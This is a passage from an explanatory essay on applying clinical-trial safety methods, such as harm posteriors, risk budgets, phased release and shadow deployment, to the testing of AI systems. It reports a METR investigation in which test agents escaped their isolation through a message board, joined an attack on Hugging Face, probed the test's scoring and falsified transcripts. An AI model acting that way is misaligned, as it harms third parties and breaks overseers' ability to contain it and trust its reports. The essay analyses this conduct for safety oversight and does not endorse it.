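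As in the Grok example, a posterior that counts all past data equally responds slowly to such changes. Suppose a setting has caused 100 harmful answers in a million exposures, the limit is 2 in 10,000, and the harm rate then triples to 3 in 10,000. The estimated rate will pass the limit only after another million exposures, which produce 300 harmful answers. If the weight of old data halves every 100,000 exposures, the estimate will pass the limit after 100,000 exposures and 30 harmful answers. However, the posterior then never rests on more than about 144,000 exposures' worth of data, so its estimate can never become very precise.

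Comparing settings over the same period helps, as it does in trials, but it isn't a complete solution. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when an operator retrains a model because its data has changed, the same change may have corrupted the new version.

### Deliberate misuse

Some users try hard to make a chatbot harmful, whereas patients don't normally try to make a drug more toxic. These users' success depends on what they know as well as on the setting. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is an attack and half of the attacks work, so the harm rate is 1 in 200,000. If someone publishes the method and attempts rise a hundredfold, the harm rate rises to 1 in 2,000 at the same setting. The share of attacks that succeed would be a steadier measure, since it stays at 50%. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so their rates don't cover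 this kind of harm.

Random assignment can help attackers find a vulnerable setting. If Thompson sampling uses such a setting in 1% of conversations, someone who starts 300 has about a 95% chance of getting it at least once. Keeping each account on one setting makes this harder, unless new accounts are easy to open. The resulting attacks may harm people who have never used the system, whereas a drug's side effects mostly affect the patient.

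### Many exposures for one person

Each patient counts once in a dose-finding trial, but the same person may use an AI system every day. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 per conversation, someone who has 20 conversations a week would have about a 10% chance of at least one harmful conversation in a year, if the risk were the same each time.

The risk of harm isn't the same for every user. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. If all the harm occurred in those conversations, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a rate of 3% among them. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion chatbot Replika and found that most harmful replies followed messages in which a simulated user expressed risky intentions or beliefs. A separate limit for vulnerable users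 would therefore protect them better than a single limit on the average across all users.

When the same people use a system repeatedly, each conversation also adds less evidence. If each user has 20 conversations and each user's outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, 30,000 conversations provide as much information as about 10,000 independent ones. An operator should keep each user on the same setting, because otherwise nobody could tell which setting caused a harm that developed over weeks.

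### Harms of unequal severity

A yes-or-no harm label counts an insult and a delusion the same. One remedy is to weight harms by severity, but then a drop in mild harms can offset a rise in severe ones. Suppose a severe harm counts as much as 1,000 mild ones. A setting that causes 2,000 mild harms and 1 severe harm per 100,000 answers would get the same total as one that causes 1,000 mild harms and 2 severe ones.

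*RADE* (2026) avoids this trade by giving separate probability budgets to harms that lack a defensible common unit. In the two-posterior method, each severity level would have its own posterior and limit, and a setting would have to satisfy every limit. *RADE* states that choosing the categories and budgets remains a value judgement. Separate limits are also difficult in practice, because the worst harms are the rarest and their posteriors have the least data.

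### When one event is already too many

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that should have been isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

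A harm posterior would have been nearly useless here. Dividing 700 by the number of agents gives a rate, but the method assumes independent exposures, and these agents recruited and helped one another. A few discoveries led to hundreds of harmful runs. The records were also unreliable, since agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A judge counting harms from those transcripts could have missed them.

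Even if runs were independent, it would be infeasible to show by testing that such an event is rare enough. To keep the chance of one below 1% over a million runs, the rate per run must be below about 1 in 100 million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 million runs without an event. Thompson sampling doesn't help with harms like these, because a harm has to happen before the method can learn from it. An operator has to rely instead on containment, restricted permissions, and stopping everything after a near miss.

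The attack also began in a test, before any customer was involved. Offline testing of a chatbot usually harms nobody, but testing agents that can reach other computers already exposes others to risk.

### What AI operators have that trials lack

Where offline tests are safe, they can measure failures that are far too rare for a clinical trial. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model still fails after safety fine-tuning, without waiting for the rare failures to appear:

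1. They calculate how fine-tuning changed the probability of each next token, then reverse the change and push beyond the original model until failures become common.
2. They choose a strength for this push from unlabelled answers, stopping short of the point where nearly every answer fails.
3. They count the failures at that strength, and use the token probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly failures become rarer as the push weakens. They then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model.

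In one example, a push of 4.5 produced 124 failures in 1,024 answers, or 12%. The fine-tuned model is at −1 on the same scale, 5.5 units away. If the logarithm of the failure rate fell by 1.5 per unit (an invented figure), the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.12·e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. This estimate is sensitive to the slope, since an error of 0.2 would triple it or cut it to a third.

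In tests, 37 of the method's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of failure rates that the researchers had measured directly. The method used at most about 1,000 labelled answers per estimate, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. But the operator must already know which failure to look for and have full access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The estimates also apply only to the prompts in the test and can't be used to predict how often users will send similar ones.

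Shadow deployment gets closer to real use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes how the new version receives real requests and the operator records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Drug trials have no equivalent, because they can't observe a drug's effects without exposing a patient to them. But shadow deployment doesn't show how users would have reacted to the answers, so it misses harm that develops over a conversation.

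AI operators can also collect large samples quickly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if the results get worse. For a service with a million interactions a day, this provides at least 50,000 exposures, enough to check a harm-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 if the labels are right. With 10,000 interactions a day, it provides 500 to 2,000. Even if none of the answers were harmful, the operator could only conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 0.6% with 500 exposures, or 0.15% with 2,000.

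Finally, an operator can withdraw a bad setting from everyone within hours, while a patient can't return a dose. But the operator has to notice the problem first. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, observes that new models and prompts rarely give a clear signal that they are working or broken, because some answers improve while others get worse. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that restoring the old version doesn't undo what an agent has already done in the outside world. For example, rolling back an agent that deleted a customer's files doesn't restore the files.

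### Phased release with a risk budget

Software companies usually release an update in stages, to a growing share of users, and at each stage compare users of the new version with users of the old one. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) automates the choice of how many users to include. The operator sets a budget for the total loss the release may cause and an accepted chance δ of exceeding it. The loss is the difference between users' outcomes on the new version and the outcomes they would have had on the old one.

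The algorithm divides δ among the stages. With ten stages and δ = 5%, each stage can have at most a 0.51% chance of exhausting the budget, since 0.9949 to the tenth power is 0.95. Each stage then includes as many users as that limit allows, up to half of those available.

In Li and colleagues' simulations, each stage had 500 users, and individual outcomes had a variance of 10 under either version. The prior for each version's average outcome had a mean of zero and a variance of 100. Before any data, the total loss from giving the new version to m users therefore has a variance of 200m² + 20m. The first term is large because nobody yet knows how the new version compares with the old one. With a budget of 500 points, the standard deviation must be no more than 500/2.57, or about 195, which allows at most 13 users.

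Suppose those 13 users do one point better on average than users of the old version. By the same calculation, the next stage can include 250 people, the maximum. If they do one point worse, it can still include 139. A safety gate might have barred the new version, but a budget allows it to continue because the expected loss is within the budget. Like SEEDA's limit, the budget applies to the total, so gains for some users offset losses for others.

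In 5,000 simulated releases, the chance of exceeding the budget was about 1.2% for four kinds of outcome, well below the accepted 5%. The method sizes each stage from earlier results, so it failed in a fifth case, where the new version got worse at every stage. Delayed harm and spreading misuse could both produce that pattern.

Li and colleagues also tested a form of Thompson sampling. It started either too aggressively or too slowly, depending on a tuning parameter, and didn't stay within the budget. But it had no safety rule, so the comparison can't show how a version with a harm posterior would have performed.

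An operator could count harmful answers as the loss and allow, say, five more than the old version would have produced. The basic model would fit very rare harms poorly, because it assumes totals are roughly normally distributed, and a stage of 5,000 users might average only half an event. Li and colleagues extend the model to other kinds of outcome.

*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) studies the related problem of how often to replace a model that the operator keeps retraining. Its budget limits the expected number of updates that are worse than the version they replace. In the paper's approximate model, the chance of such an update is Φ(−(μ/σ)·√w), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, w is the time between updates, and μ/σ measures how steadily retraining improves the model.

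Suppose μ/σ is 0.84 per month and training produces 12 monthly versions. Releasing every version means 11 updates, each with a 20% chance of making performance worse, so 2.2 bad updates on average. Releasing every third version means three updates, each with a 7% chance, so about 0.2 bad updates on average. The algorithm searches all possible schedules for the one with the highest expected benefit within the budget. Zhou and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on data from a large stroke trial, where it did better than updating at fixed intervals. However, it counts an update as bad only if average performance falls, so an update that helped most users but seriously harmed a few could still count as good.

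### Consent and independent oversight

Unlike Matchpoint's patients, who had to give consent, users in an A/B test often don't know they are in one. Companies can reply that they could have released the same version to everyone, and that trying it on 5% first exposes fewer people. This argument is strong for phased release but weaker for Thompson sampling, which keeps giving some users a version that already looks worse, because the results may be informative.

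Asking for volunteers would respect users' choices, but volunteers may differ from other users, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to sign up. An operator could instead borrow exclusion criteria from trials and keep sensitive conversations on the safe baseline. OpenAI already reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models. A judge with many false alarms is good enough, because if it wrongly diverts 1% of ordinary conversations, those users simply get the baseline. But if sensitive conversations are excluded, the operator learns nothing about how the new setting affects vulnerable people, and has to find out before releasing it to them.

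One user may also be in several experiments at once. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) proposes a company-wide limit on the total privacy risk from experiments that someone could link together. A similar limit could cap each user's total risk of harm across experiments.

METR's investigation shows how far AI testing is from having anything like a drug trial's monitoring committee. The investigation began after the attack, at the invitation of OpenAI, which set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI withheld nothing else important to them. But it acknowledges that, when drafting and redacting the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting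 investigators.

The United States has a more formal arrangement for medical AI. As Zhou and colleagues note, FDA guidance lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate later changes. A regulator can then examine the rules for updating before any update reaches patients. The guidance covers only medical devices.
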